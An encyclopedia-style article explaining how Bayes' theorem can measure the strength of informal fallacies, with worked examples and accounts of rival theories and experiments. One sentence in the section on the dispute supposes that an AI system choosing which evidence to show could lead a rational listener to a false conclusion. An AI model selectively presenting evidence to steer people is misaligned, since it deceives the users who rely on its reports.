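# Bayesian accounts of informal fallacies

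## Fallacies, evidence and Bayes' theorem

An informal fallacy is an argument that textbooks call faulty because of its content or use rather than because it breaks a rule of formal logic. Examples include circular arguments, appeals to authority and arguments from ignorance. Since about 2004, the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, with several colleagues, have argued that many such arguments provide some evidence for their conclusions, and that Bayes' theorem, a formula for revising beliefs, can be used to calculate how much.

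### Arguments, validity and three suspect cases

An argument, in the sense that logicians use, consists of one or more premises and a single conclusion. The premises are the statements someone offers as reasons, and the conclusion is the statement those reasons should support. (In everyday English an argument is also a dispute between people. *Rational argument, rational inference* separates the two senses, and some of the quarrel over fallacies comes from theorists who have different ones in mind.)

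An argument is deductively valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore Socrates is mortal" is valid, and so is every other argument with the pattern "all X are Y; Z is X; so Z is Y", because validity depends only on the pattern. The premises need not be true. "All fish are mammals; Socrates is a fish; so Socrates is a mammal" is valid, with two false premises and a true conclusion.

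A formal fallacy is an argument with an invalid logical form, such as "If a bird is a swan, it is white; this bird is white; so it is a swan." This form is invalid whatever the subject, so a reader can find the mistake without knowing that many white birds are geese. Form alone is not enough to identify an informal fallacy. Rodrigues writes in *Informal Fallacies* that the mistake lies partly in the content, and that even a valid argument can commit one.

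The philosopher C. L. Hamblin, quoted in Oklahoma State University's open logic textbook, found that the tradition from Aristotle onwards defined a fallacious argument as one that "seems to be valid but is not so." This definition is too broad, because an invalid inference can still be sensible. Someone who hears a car's engine running and concludes that somebody is inside has reasoned sensibly, even though the inference is invalid because the car could be empty. In most everyday reasoning, the premises make the conclusion more likely but don't guarantee it.

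The definition also misses some fallacies because they are valid arguments. The nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately gave the example of a speaker who says that unlimited freedom of speech must benefit the state, because it is in the community's interest that everyone should enjoy perfect liberty of expression. The premise restates the conclusion, so the argument is valid but gives nobody a reason to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, which recounts the example, uses a looser working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems to be better than it really is. This leaves open how to measure how good an argument is.

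Three cases will come up again and again.

- "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." This is an argument from ignorance, in which the lack of evidence against a claim serves as evidence for it.
- "The Bible is true, because it says so." This is a circular argument. The premise is a reason only for someone who already trusts the Bible. Descartes described a longer loop, in which people believe the Bible because it is the word of God and believe in God because the Bible tells them to.
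- "This rash is harmless, because a doctor says so." This is an appeal to authority. Textbooks object when the supposed authority has no competence in the matter, or when the experts disagree and the arguer cites only some of them.

The doctor's word already looks better than the other two, and most people would act on it. Its weight depends on how good the doctor is, which traditional ways of evaluating arguments don't take into account, as Hahn, Harris and Corner point out in *Argument Content and Argument Source*. Some arguments of the same kind as the ghost argument are also reasonable. "This drug is safe, because clinical trials found no side effects" moves from an absence of evidence to a conclusion too, and regulators rely on arguments of that kind. Hahn (2020) points out in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* that the drug argument has the same structure after one sloppy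 trial as after fifty careful ones, yet the support for its conclusion is very different. A purely structural test misses that difference, but probability theory can represent it.

### Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, which is the degree of belief a person should have in a claim after seeing some evidence. The posterior depends on the prior, which is the person's degree of belief before seeing the evidence, and on how much better the claim predicts the evidence than the claim's denial does. These probabilities are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1 rather than frequencies, so they can be assigned to claims about a single event, such as the claim that Oswald killed Kennedy.

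As a formula, with C for the claim, ¬C for its denial and e for the evidence:

P(C|e) = P(e|C) × P(C) / [ P(e|C) × P(C) + P(e|¬C) × P(¬C) ]

P(C) is the prior, and P(C|e), read "the probability of C given e", is the posterior. The numerator is the probability that the claim is true and the evidence turns up. The denominator is the probability that the evidence turns up, whether the claim is true or false.

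The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example whose answer can be checked by counting. It considers a person picked at random from the roughly 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000. About 2.4 million of them died during that year, so the prior probability that this person died is 0.0087. Learning that the person was 75 or older raises the probability, because 57% of those who died were in that age group, compared with about 5.6% of those who survived. The numerator in Bayes' theorem is 0.57 × 0.0087, or about 0.005. The denominator adds 0.056 × 0.9913 to this, giving about 0.06. The posterior is 0.082. Counting gives the same figure, since 1.36 million of the roughly 16.6 million people in that age group died.

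For arguments a second form of the theorem is handier. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its denial, so a probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is P(e|C) / P(e|¬C), the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. In the mortality example it is 0.57/0.056, or about 10, so learning the person's age multiplies the odds of death by about 10. Death is still unlikely, because the odds started at less than 1 in 100. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so belief should not change. A ratio below 1 means the evidence counts against the claim.

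Suppose, with invented numbers, that the doctor in the rash example calls a harmless rash harmless 60% of the time, sending the other 40% of these patients to a specialist as a precaution, and wrongly calls a harmful rash harmless 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio of "the doctor says it is harmless" is then 0.6/0.2 = 3. One worried patient starts with a probability of 0.2 that the rash is harmless, and another patient starts with 0.8.

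| Prior | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.92 |

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 0.75 give 0.75/1.75 = 0.43, and odds of 12 give 12/13 = 0.92. Both patients heard the same words from the same doctor and gave them the same weight, but one still thinks the rash is probably harmful, while the other has more or less stopped worrying.

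### Two things that people call strength

The strength of the doctor's statement as an argument can be understood in two ways, and the research literature has used both. The first is how convinced the listener should end up, which is the posterior. In this sense the argument was strong for the second patient and weak for the first. The second is how strongly the argument pushes the listener towards the conclusion, and in this sense it was equally strong for both. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, distinguish the two and call the second "force", with the likelihood ratio as one way to measure it. Philosophers of science make much the same distinction between the total evidence for a hypothesis and the increment that a new finding adds.

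From here on, "force" means the likelihood ratio and "posterior" means the resulting degree of belief. When a researcher writes only of "strength", it matters which of the two they meant.

The likelihood ratio is only one way to measure the strength of an argument, though. Measured by the difference in probability, the same argument from the doctor had about twice as much effect on the worrier (0.23) as on the other patient (0.12). The usual measures always agree about whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, and about which of two pieces supports a given claim more. They can disagree when one piece of evidence bears on two different claims. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem*, a student passes an exam, which raises both the probability that she took algebra and the probability that she took geometry. Dividing each posterior probability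 by its prior gives 1.88 for one course and 1.42 for the other. Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds reverses the order, giving 2.16 and 106.2.

The likelihood ratio is an attractive measure of an argument's force because it leaves out the listener's prior. The biostatistician Richard Royall went further and held that science should report only likelihood ratios, since priors are personal and usually unknown. But the ratio still depends on some subjective judgments. If the rash is not harmless, it might be measles or a slow infection, and the doctor may miss one far more often than the other. The 20% figure averages over these possibilities, weighted by how probable each one is, so two patients who suspect different diseases could reasonably give the doctor's word different force.

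Still, the separation is useful in a disagreement, because people who start from different priors can agree about the force of an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion. If they disagree about the force as well, Hahn and Oaksford note, they must also differ about how likely the evidence was under each hypothesis. More evidence tends to bring their conclusions closer together. Five separate pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 3, multiply the odds by 243 and bring the two patients to 0.98 and above 0.99. But evidence cannot change the mind of a listener whose prior is 0, because zero odds multiplied by anything are still zero, or of one whose prior is 1.

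### What people ought to believe, and what they do believe

Everything so far has been about a norm, what a person ought to believe after hearing an argument. Finding out what people actually come to believe takes experiments. If the worrier hears the doctor and settles at 0.43, her belief fits the norm. If she jumps to 0.9 on the same assumptions about the doctor, she has overreacted, and a psychologist can measure by how much. The two questions are easy to confuse, and Bayesians, in the words of the encyclopedia article *Bayes, Bayes' Theorem, Bayesian Approach to Philosophy of Science*, "alternate between a descriptive and a prescriptive tone". If people's judgments match the theorem, that does not prove it right as a norm, and a mismatch does not refute it. Hahn compares inferring what should convince people from what does convince them to inferring a duty to litter from the litter on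 the street.

The norm therefore needs its own support, and one argument for it concerns bets. Suppose that exactly one of two men, A and B, struck the other, and a juror thinks there is a 0.6 probability that it was A and a 0.5 probability that it was B. If she bets according to these beliefs, she will pay $6 for a ticket that returns $10 if it was A and $5 for a ticket that returns $10 if it was B, so she will lose $1 whoever did it. Degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability never expose anyone to such a sure loss. This shows only that beliefs must fit together, and beliefs that fit together can still be wrong. A second argument concerns accuracy. If we measure inaccuracy by the squared distance between beliefs and the truth, as forecasters often do, coherent probabilities and Bayesian updating minimise it across all the states of the world that the person can conceive of. This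 gives people who want accurate beliefs in that sense a reason to follow the norm, though Hahn does not claim that it binds everyone.

A person can follow the Bayesian norm fully and still end up with a false belief, because the theorem does not test whether its inputs are accurate. In the earlier example, a drug is said to be safe "because no side effects were found". Suppose a listener assumes that proper trials took place, that they would have caught a toxic drug four times in five, and that a safe drug gets a clean result nine times in ten. A clean record then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 in favour of safety, which should take her from a prior of 0.5 to a posterior of 0.82. But if the manufacturer never ran any trials, the record was certain to show no side effects whether or not the drug was safe. The true likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the record gives no support for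 safety. The listener was misled but not irrational, since 0.82 follows from her assumptions. She would be irrational if she knew that nobody had run a trial and still moved to 0.82.

A listener who was misled and one who reasoned badly can look identical from the outside. Telling them apart requires knowing what the listener assumed about where the evidence came from, and many people who call others gullible don't check this. The distinction is also not always sharp. If our listener had good grounds to suspect that the manufacturer skips its trials and ignored them, she failed to use evidence she had and was not simply misled. A true belief doesn't prove good reasoning either, since, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, bad reasoning can arrive at the truth when its errors cancel out.

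### The dispute

Theorists disagree about what makes a fallacy faulty. An older view locates the fault in the argument's form, while the later pragma-dialectical school of argumentation theory locates it in the conduct of the discussion. For example, someone who argues that ghosts exist because nobody has disproved them is trying to shift the burden of proof, which the rules of reasonable discussion forbid. Hahn replies that this mistakes effect for cause, because the move is illegitimate only if the argument was already weak. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, find that each suspect type of argument shares its structure with widely accepted arguments, and they attribute the weakness of the textbook examples to their content. Critics of the Bayesian account doubt that everyday arguments come with probabilities at all. A separate, descriptive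 question is whether people weigh such arguments roughly as Bayes' theorem requires or are swayed by how much they like the conclusion. Even if people weigh them correctly, a speaker who chooses which evidence to show, such as a manufacturer or an AI system, may be able to lead a perfectly rational listener to a wrong conclusion.

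## The view that fallacies are faults of form or of conduct in a discussion

Aristotle drew up the oldest surviving list of fallacies, which has thirteen entries, for a kind of debate in which one player asks questions and the other tries to answer without contradicting himself. The list includes begging the question, a name that is literal in that setting, because the questioner begs his opponent to grant the very point he has to prove. In 1690 John Locke named several more patterns. In an *argumentum ad verecundiam* a speaker cites eminent people so that disagreeing looks immodest, and in an *argumentum ad ignorantiam* a speaker demands that the opponent either accept a proof or produce a better one. Aristotle and Locke were both describing things that one debater does to another.

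Textbook writers later kept many of the names and changed what they meant. In *Two-Tier Fallacy Theory*, the argumentation theorists Hinton and Wagemans (2025) point out that Locke did not use the word "fallacy" for his patterns, and that his *ad verecundiam* was not an appeal to expert opinion. By the twentieth century students were learning a list of names with a stock example for each. Hamblin complained in 1970 that this "standard treatment" rested on validity, and that nobody had a theory of what goes wrong in the arguments on the list. Hans Hansen later showed that Hamblin had oversimplified the history, since many earlier authors had not used validity as their test, but the complaint about the missing theory remained influential.

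A theory of formal fallacies already existed, and its results don't depend on who applies it, which is an advantage over methods that rely on the judge's opinion of the subject matter. But the car engine and Whately's speaker showed that validity is a poor guide to whether an argument is good. "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" has the same invalid form as the swan argument, and Aristotle discussed an inference from wet ground to rain.

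### Breaking the rules of a discussion

From the 1980s, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst at the University of Amsterdam developed pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats fallacies as faults in the conduct of a discussion. The name combines "pragma", because arguing is something people do with words, and "dialectics", because it takes two parties. They start from an ideal they call a critical discussion, in which people who disagree try to settle whether a standpoint is acceptable, and ask what rules such a discussion needs to succeed. In their theory, any breach of those rules is a fallacy because it makes the disagreement harder to resolve.

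One rule, on the burden of proof, requires anyone who puts forward a standpoint to defend it if the other party asks. Another, on starting points, forbids either party to treat a premise as agreed when it isn't, or to go back on a premise they did agree on.

Suppose Ana claims that a footbridge is unsafe and Ben asks her why. If she answers "prove to me that it's safe", she breaks the burden-of-proof rule. The discussion stalls because Ben still doubts her claim and has no argument to examine. If she answers "because nobody can cross it safely", she has given a reason, and the inference is valid. But Ben doubts that the bridge is unsafe, so he can hardly have agreed that nobody can cross it safely. Ana has treated the disputed claim as common ground, which breaks the rule about starting points. This rule explains what is wrong with begging the question, which a test of validity cannot explain.

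Pragma-dialectics also covers misconduct that involves no argument, such as shouting an opponent down. A speaker who does this offers no evidence and keeps the opponent's from being heard. Hahn and Oaksford accept this part of the theory. They write that even with a perfect measure of argument strength, people would need rules of engagement, because the argument someone suppresses by force might have been the strongest.

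Theorists in this family disagree about how widely the rules apply. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton thought that the rules vary with the purpose of the conversation, and that a fallacy is a technique with legitimate uses that, in a given case, hinders the conversation's proper goal. On his view, evading the burden of proof is a fallacy in a scientific discussion but may be reasonable in some legal settings, as when a defendant declines to explain where she was. Pragma-dialecticians always count such evasion as a fallacy. Maarten Boudry, Fabio Paglieri and Massimo Pigliucci objected to pragma-dialectics in 2015 that real quarrels rarely meet the conditions of a critical discussion, so its rules seldom apply. A pragma-dialectician could answer that an ideal can serve as a standard even for people who fall short of it.

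### Schemes and critical questions

Walton's other contribution was a catalogue of argumentation schemes, the recurring patterns of everyday argument. The version he published with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008 has about sixty. One is the argument from sign: B is generally true when its sign A is true; A is true here; so B is true here. For example, wet streets are a sign of rain.

Each scheme comes with critical questions. For the argument from sign, a critic can ask how closely the sign is linked to what it signifies, and whether something else would explain the sign better. Until someone raises such a question, the conclusion stands as a presumption, meaning that people may act on it while remaining ready to drop it. If a neighbour mentions that a cleaning lorry hosed the street at six, the presumption that it rained lapses unless the arguer has an answer.

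The lorry undermines the inference from the wet street to rain, but it doesn't show that the night was dry. The philosopher John Pollock called this an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater, such as a weather station's record of no rain, counts directly against the conclusion. The distinction is now used well beyond Walton's work.

On this account, an argument type is never a fallacy in itself. An appeal to an expert is acceptable until it fails one of its six critical questions, on matters such as the expert's field and honesty. Walton called the inference "plausible reasoning" and considered it neither deductive nor inductive. Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal (2014), in *Encuentros cercanos con argumentos del "tercer tipo"* ("Close encounters with arguments of the 'third kind'"), trace the idea back to a Greek example. Two men have fought, and a court has to decide who struck first. The smaller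 man asks why he would start a fight he was bound to lose, and without other evidence the jury finds this plausible. The bigger man's side then shows that the smaller man is a trained boxer with convictions for brawling, and the jury has to reconsider.

Any Bayesian could give the same account, treating the boxing as evidence that changes the odds. Plausibility differs from probability in its arithmetic, which the philosopher Nicholas Rescher worked out in 1976. He gave statements values up to 1 according to the reliability of their sources. Since two good sources can contradict each other, a statement and its denial can both have a plausibility of 0.9, whereas their probabilities must add up to 1.

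Rescher reasonably wanted a way to reason from conflicting records. John Woods and Walton argued in 1982 that probability theory can't handle such conflicts, because nothing has a probability given a contradiction. But a listener who hears two experts disagree learns that one asserted the claim and the other denied it, and these two facts don't contradict each other. If the assertion has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the denial a ratio of 1/4, the ratios multiply to 1 and her belief doesn't change.

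### The weakest link

Theophrastus' rule, named after Aristotle's successor, applies to arguments whose premises work together. Under this rule, the conclusion of a deductive argument is exactly as plausible as its least plausible premise, however many premises there are. Pollock adopted the same idea as his "weakest link principle".

Rescher supplied a good case for testing Theophrastus' rule. An object lies somewhere in a three-by-three grid. One informant reports that it is in the second column, another that it is in the middle row, and each report has a 0.7 probability of being right. If both are right, the object is in the central square. The rule gives this conclusion a value of 0.7. If the informants make their mistakes independently, probability theory gives it 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Somebody who paid $7 for a ticket that returns $10 if the object is in the central square would then lose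 $2.10 on average.

Rescher found 0.49 paradoxical, because it makes a conclusion from two fairly reliable informants more likely false than true. The figure looks less strange when we compare the central square with each of the others. Before the reports, each square had a probability of 1/9, or about 0.11. Afterwards the central square has 0.49 and no other square has more than 0.105. The reports make the central square far more likely than any other single square, even though the object is still slightly more likely to be outside it.

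Without independence the probability can range from 0.4, if the informants' mistakes overlap as little as possible, to 0.7, if one is right whenever the other is. So the minimum is a ceiling, as the computer scientist Verheij, in *Arguments and Their Strength*, explains, and Theophrastus' rule turns the ceiling into the answer. (In other arguments the conclusion might be true even though a premise is false, which would raise its probability. In the grid it can't be, because the object is in the central square only if both reports are right.)

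Theophrastus' rule can rank arguments wrongly, so it can't be defended just by saying that plausibility values aren't probabilities, even though Rescher did intend them only for ranking statements as more or less acceptable. Suppose one argument has ten independent premises at 0.75 each and another has two independent premises at 0.7 each. The rule ranks the first argument higher, by 0.75 to 0.7, but the probability that all its premises are true is about 0.06, against 0.49 for the second.

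Pollock had two reasons for accepting the rule anyway. The minimum is quick to compute, which mattered because he was building a computer program that reasons. He also thought it absurd that combining many highly probable premises should make a conclusion doubtful. Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal illustrate the worry with a survey of 1,000 people, 790 of whom say they oppose state sponsorship of bullfights. If each answer has a 0.999 chance of recording the person's real opinion, the probability that all 1,000 are correct is 0.37. This low probability is reasonable, because we should expect about one answer to be wrong. We should therefore doubt that exactly 790 people are opposed, but remain almost certain that the number is close to 790.

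Verheij gives a simpler reason not to combine conclusions freely. If one witness says that Smith committed a crime and another says that Jones did, there is some support for each claim, but not for the claim that both did it.

When Walton applies the rule to testimony, the results are stranger. If a claim has a plausibility of 0.2 and its source has a reliability of 0.8, the argument is worth at most 0.2. The worried patient from the rash example, whose belief started at 0.2, could then never become more confident, however good her doctor was. By Bayes' theorem, a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise her belief to 0.43. The rule at first seems to handle begging the question better. Because the conclusion is one of the premises, the argument can never make it more plausible than it already was. This may be too sweeping, since Hahn and Oaksford think that some circular arguments, including scientific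 ones, are good.

Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal found no experiment in which people followed the rules of plausible reasoning. In their own experiments, people rated arguments with jointly necessary premises above the weakest premise. Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal concluded that a Bayesian model described these ratings better, but they say this does not make it a better standard for how people should reason. The ratings also conflict with probability theory if the participants were judging how likely it was that all the premises were true. Walton left open the possibility that plausible reasoning would turn out to be a form of probability.

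### The same argument in two towns

A defender of schemes or discussion rules could drop Theophrastus' rule, which is only one part of this approach, but would still face a harder problem. Suppose one person in each of two towns says "it rained last night, because the street is wet". Nobody washes the streets in the first town, but a lorry hoses them every other night in the second. Both speakers use the same scheme and answer a request for reasons with a true premise that their listeners accept, without breaking the rules on starting points or the burden of proof. Yet the argument is strong in the first town and weak in the second. The drug example already showed that an argument's structure doesn't determine its strength, and Hahn and Oaksford add that its role in a discussion doesn't either.

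Van Eemeren and Grootendorst can reply that another of their rules forbids treating a standpoint as conclusively defended unless the defence uses a suitable scheme correctly. Walton can reply that his second critical question, whether something else accounts for the sign, covers the lorry. Both replies are right, but in the second town the answer to that question is "about half the time", and neither theory determines whether the presumption still holds given that answer. Walton and his co-authors raised a related problem about experts, asking whether a listener must accept the conclusion once the arguer has answered all six questions.

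Hinton and Wagemans blame some of the confusion on fallacy names, which people use both to describe an argument and to condemn it. Some authors discuss good slippery-slope arguments, while others take the name to imply a mistake. Walton's catalogue has eleven sub-types of the appeal to popular opinion and no step-by-step way to choose among them, so analysts may pick the scheme that matches the fault they already suspect. Hinton and Wagemans therefore propose classifying an argument before judging it.

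Their example is "This book is great because it was written by Javier Marías." The analyst first rewrites the argument in a standard form and notes that the premise and conclusion share a subject, the book. She then notes that the argument moves from a fact to a value judgement. Finally she states the often unspoken link that makes the premise support the conclusion, which they call the lever. Here the lever is that being by Marías makes a book great. None of these steps implies that the argument is good or bad.

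Evaluation comes afterwards, through a list of questions about the exchange, the reasoning and the wording. Is the argument on the topic? Did Marías write the book? Does his authorship give enough support for calling it great? Does "great" mean important or enjoyable? The authors conclude that fallacies are "defects, not forms". An argument is fallacious when it fails one of these questions, and the fallacy is named after the failure. A vague argument has a fault of clarity, and a circular argument has a fault of productivity.

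The separation is useful because an analyst can no longer dismiss an argument merely by naming its type, and two people who disagree can find the question they disagree on. In the wet-street case they disagree about the lever, since the argument has the same type in both towns. On that question, Hinton and Wagemans accept that the analyst must often judge how strong the support needs to be, and they offer no way to calculate how strong it is.

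Hahn and other Bayesians would fill this gap by merging the two traditions. They keep the schemes as a record of how people argue and what is worth checking, and use probability for the inference. The critical questions about a sign then become questions about the likelihood ratio. Suppose that in both towns the probability of rain is 0.3 each night, and the street is wet after 95% of rainy nights. In the first town the street is also wet after 5% of dry nights, and in the second after 50%.

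| What the listener knows | Likelihood ratio | Probability of rain |
|---|---|---|
| First town, street is wet | 0.95/0.05 = 19 | 0.89 |
| Second town, street is wet | 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 | 0.45 |
| Second town, street is wet, lorry came | 1 | 0.3 |

In the last row, the lorry would have wetted the street whether or not it rained, and its timetable doesn't depend on the weather, so the wet street is no evidence for or against rain. The undercutting defeater returns the listener to her prior. The scheme failed in the middle row, where learning that the street is wet raises the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.45, but rain is still less likely than not.

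The merger requires someone to supply the 5% and the 50%, and critics doubt that everyday arguments come with such numbers. It also leaves the rules of conduct largely unchanged. When Ana tells Ben to prove that the bridge is safe, she hasn't given him a reason to weigh, though he might fairly take her refusal to give one as a sign that she doesn't have one.

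## The view that fallacies are arguments whose strength depends on content

The wet street was good evidence of rain in one town and poor evidence in the other, although both speakers gave the same argument. Bayesians think the strength of the textbook fallacies also depends on their content. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" has the same structure as "the book is in the library, because the catalogue doesn't say it's on loan", but most people would trust the catalogue enough to go and look for the book. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that the textbook examples are "not unsound but simply weak".

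Kevin Korb independently reached a similar view in *Bayesian Informal Logic and Fallacy* (2003), where he found more merit in a range of traditional fallacies than people generally acknowledge. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) then proposed treating the fallacies as a taxonomy of argument forms that can be weak or strong depending on their content. The content matters because it determines the probabilities. A catalogue would almost certainly record a loan, so a missing record is evidence that there was no loan. The lack of a disproof of ghosts is not evidence that they exist, because nobody would have disproved them either way.

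*The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation* (Corner, 2008), a doctoral thesis that Hahn supervised, gives two circular arguments. In one, a speaker who is asked how he knows that God exists answers that the Bible says so and the Bible is the word of God. In the other, a speaker who is asked how he knows that electrons exist answers that we can see 3 cm tracks in a cloud chamber, and that such tracks are signatures of electrons. Both answers rely on the claim they are meant to support, and both come at the same point in a conversation, so the form of the dialogue can't explain why the electron argument seems much better.

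Measuring an argument's strength by its content can also identify irrelevant arguments. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, imagine someone who denies that a book is in the library "because the moon is made of cheese". A diagram showing only which arguments attack which would record this as a counter-argument. In Bayesian terms it has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence either way, since the moon's composition doesn't depend on where the book is.

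### What the probabilities predict

If this is right, belief in a conclusion should rise with the prior, the amount of evidence, and how well the evidence separates true claims from false ones. Suppose a trial reports that a new drug causes headaches. Such trials detect a side effect 80% of the time when it is real and report it 20% of the time when it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The table changes one factor at a time, again with invented numbers.

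| Case | Prior | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial, open-minded listener | 0.5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| One trial, doubtful listener | 0.2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Two independent trials that agree | 0.5 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 0.94 |
| One trial with only 5% false alarms | 0.5 | 0.8/0.05 = 16 | 0.94 |

A second trial raises the listener's confidence exactly as much as cutting the false alarm rate from 20% to 5%. The doubtful listener ends up less convinced, like the worried patient in the rash example.

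These predictions conflict with any theory that judges arguments by form alone. They don't distinguish the Bayesian account from other theories in which argument strength comes in degrees, because almost anyone would expect more and better evidence to be more convincing. Distinguishing those theories requires measuring how much people's beliefs change.

### How researchers test the predictions

In the early experiments, participants read a short dialogue in which one character gives another an argument, then rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the second character should be. In one experiment with 73 participants, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) varied how strongly the second character already believed the claim, how reliable the source was, and whether the argument was positive ("this drug has side effects, because trials found some") or negative ("it has none, because trials found none").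 Ratings were higher for strong prior beliefs, reliable sources and positive arguments, as the Bayesian analysis predicted.

Participants are asked how convinced the character should be, so their answers correspond to the posterior, and Bayes' theorem requires prior belief to affect them. The same effect would look like bias if participants had rated the force of the argument. Studies that ask only about "strength" are therefore harder to interpret, because the word could mean either.

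Ratings can show that people respond to the right factors in the right direction, but not that they respond by the right amount, since a 7 on the scale needn't mean a probability of 0.7. *Rational argument, rational inference* still defends such qualitative tests. Philosophers of science have long asked whether probability theory justifies the intuition that surprising or diverse evidence should count for more, and they can answer that without measuring anyone's exact degree of belief.

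A more demanding method is to fit a formula to the data. Researchers look for the probabilities that bring the theorem's output closest to what participants said. Oaksford, Nick Chater and Joanne Larkin did this in 2000 for inferences from conditionals, such as "if a bird is a swan, it is white". The invalid step from "this bird is white" to "it is a swan" has the probability

P(swan|white) = P(white|swan) × P(swan) / P(white)

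If 10% of birds are swans and 95% of swans are white, the probability that a white bird is a swan is 0.32 when 30% of all birds are white, and 0.79 when only 12% are. So affirming the consequent, a formal fallacy, can be a reasonable inference when few other birds are white. One Bayesian model accounted for 99% of the variance in how often people drew each of four conditional inferences, two valid and two invalid. But researchers who choose the probabilities after seeing people's answers have some freedom to make the model fit, and critics say this freedom explains too much of its success.

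Later studies ask each participant for the probabilities, so the researcher can't adjust a free parameter to hide a gap between the theorem and the participant's judgment. Suppose a participant gives a claim a prior probability of 0.4 and says that the evidence would turn up 70% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Bayes' theorem then gives a posterior of 0.28/(0.28 + 0.12) = 0.7. If she rates her final belief at 0.5, she has updated less than the theorem requires.

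A match in this kind of test shows that a participant's beliefs fit together. It doesn't show that her estimates were sensible, since somebody with absurd ideas about how drug trials work can pass. It also doesn't show that she used anything like Bayes' theorem in her head. She might also have adjusted her answers to agree with one another because the researcher asked for all of them.

### The slippery slope as a decision

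Some arguments recommend an action, and a posterior probability isn't enough to evaluate them. Stancu quotes an example from Hahn and Oaksford, that cannabis should stay banned because legalising it will eventually increase the use of cocaine or heroin. Textbooks call this a slippery slope, an argument against a harmless-looking first step because it will lead to something terrible. Its strength depends on how likely that outcome is and how bad it would be.

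Decision theory combines the two. An outcome's utility is a number for how good or bad a person finds it. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability given the action. In the table below, a listener thinks that legalising cannabis would bring benefits worth 10 units, apart from any slippery slope. She rates a rise in heroin use as a harm of 100 and, because she mildly dislikes reggae, a rise in reggae listening as a harm of 1.

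| Feared outcome | Probability if cannabis is legal | Probability if it stays banned | Extra expected harm from legalising | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More heroin use, strong link | 0.30 | 0.10 | 20 | Keep the ban |
| More heroin use, weak link | 0.12 | 0.10 | 2 | Legalise |
| More reggae listening | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.4 | Legalise |

The reggae argument is poor even though its prediction is the most likely to come true. The strength of the heroin argument depends on how closely the two drugs are linked, which is an empirical question. A listener who thought heroin harmless would have no reason to accept the argument, however strong the link. Decision theory allows for this because it uses the listener's own utilities.

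The table also shows why she needs the probability under the ban. In the weak-link row, the expected harm after legalisation is 0.12 × 100 = 12, which is more than the benefit of 10. But heroin use might well rise under the ban too, and legalising adds only 2 to the expected harm. Corner sometimes describes the strength of a slippery slope using only the probability of the outcome given the first step. This works if the outcome can't happen without the first step, but in politics it usually can.

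Corner tested whether people respond to both how bad the feared outcome is and how likely it is. Sixty psychology students each read four slippery slope arguments on different topics and rated them from 0 (unconvincing) to 10 (very convincing). In the arguments about voluntary euthanasia, the feared outcome was either a rise in "medical murder" or psychological harm to other terminally ill patients. The British Medical Association either gave a reason to expect this outcome or offered a reassurance, such as that doctors would have strict guidelines.

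He repeated the experiment three times with slightly different topics and a total of 313 participants. Each time, participants found the arguments more convincing when the outcomes were likely, and also when they were worse. The differences ranged from about 0.75 to 1.4 points. In one of the repeats, with 76 students, arguments with likely outcomes averaged 5.8 and those with unlikely outcomes 4.4. He later published work on slippery slopes with Hahn and Oaksford (2011).

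The results fit less well with the claim that people multiply probability by harm. If they did, making an outcome worse should affect ratings more when the outcome is likely than when it is unlikely. For example, doubling a harm from 5 to 10 adds 4 units of expected harm at a probability of 0.8 but only 2 at 0.4. Corner found no such interaction when he pooled the four experiments. The interaction was statistically significant in one of them, with 97 sixth-form students, but in the opposite direction. The worse outcome raised ratings by about 0.3 points when it was likely and about 1.1 when it was unlikely.

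People may add the two considerations together, or they may multiply them while the rating scale hides this by compressing differences at its upper end. Average ratings of 5 or 6 leave some room at the top, which counts slightly against compression. Ratings can't settle which explanation is right, and the experiments give more support to the decision-theoretic account's claim that both considerations matter than to its claim that people multiply them.

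Another of Corner's experiments showed a clearer departure from the norm. It used ordinary arguments from bad consequences, which asked people to make a small or a large sacrifice to prevent an outcome. Participants rated the same outcome as slightly less bad when preventing it required a larger sacrifice. In decision theory, how bad an outcome is doesn't depend on what it takes to prevent it. Corner suggests that people who didn't want to make the sacrifice played down the danger so that they could feel comfortable refusing.

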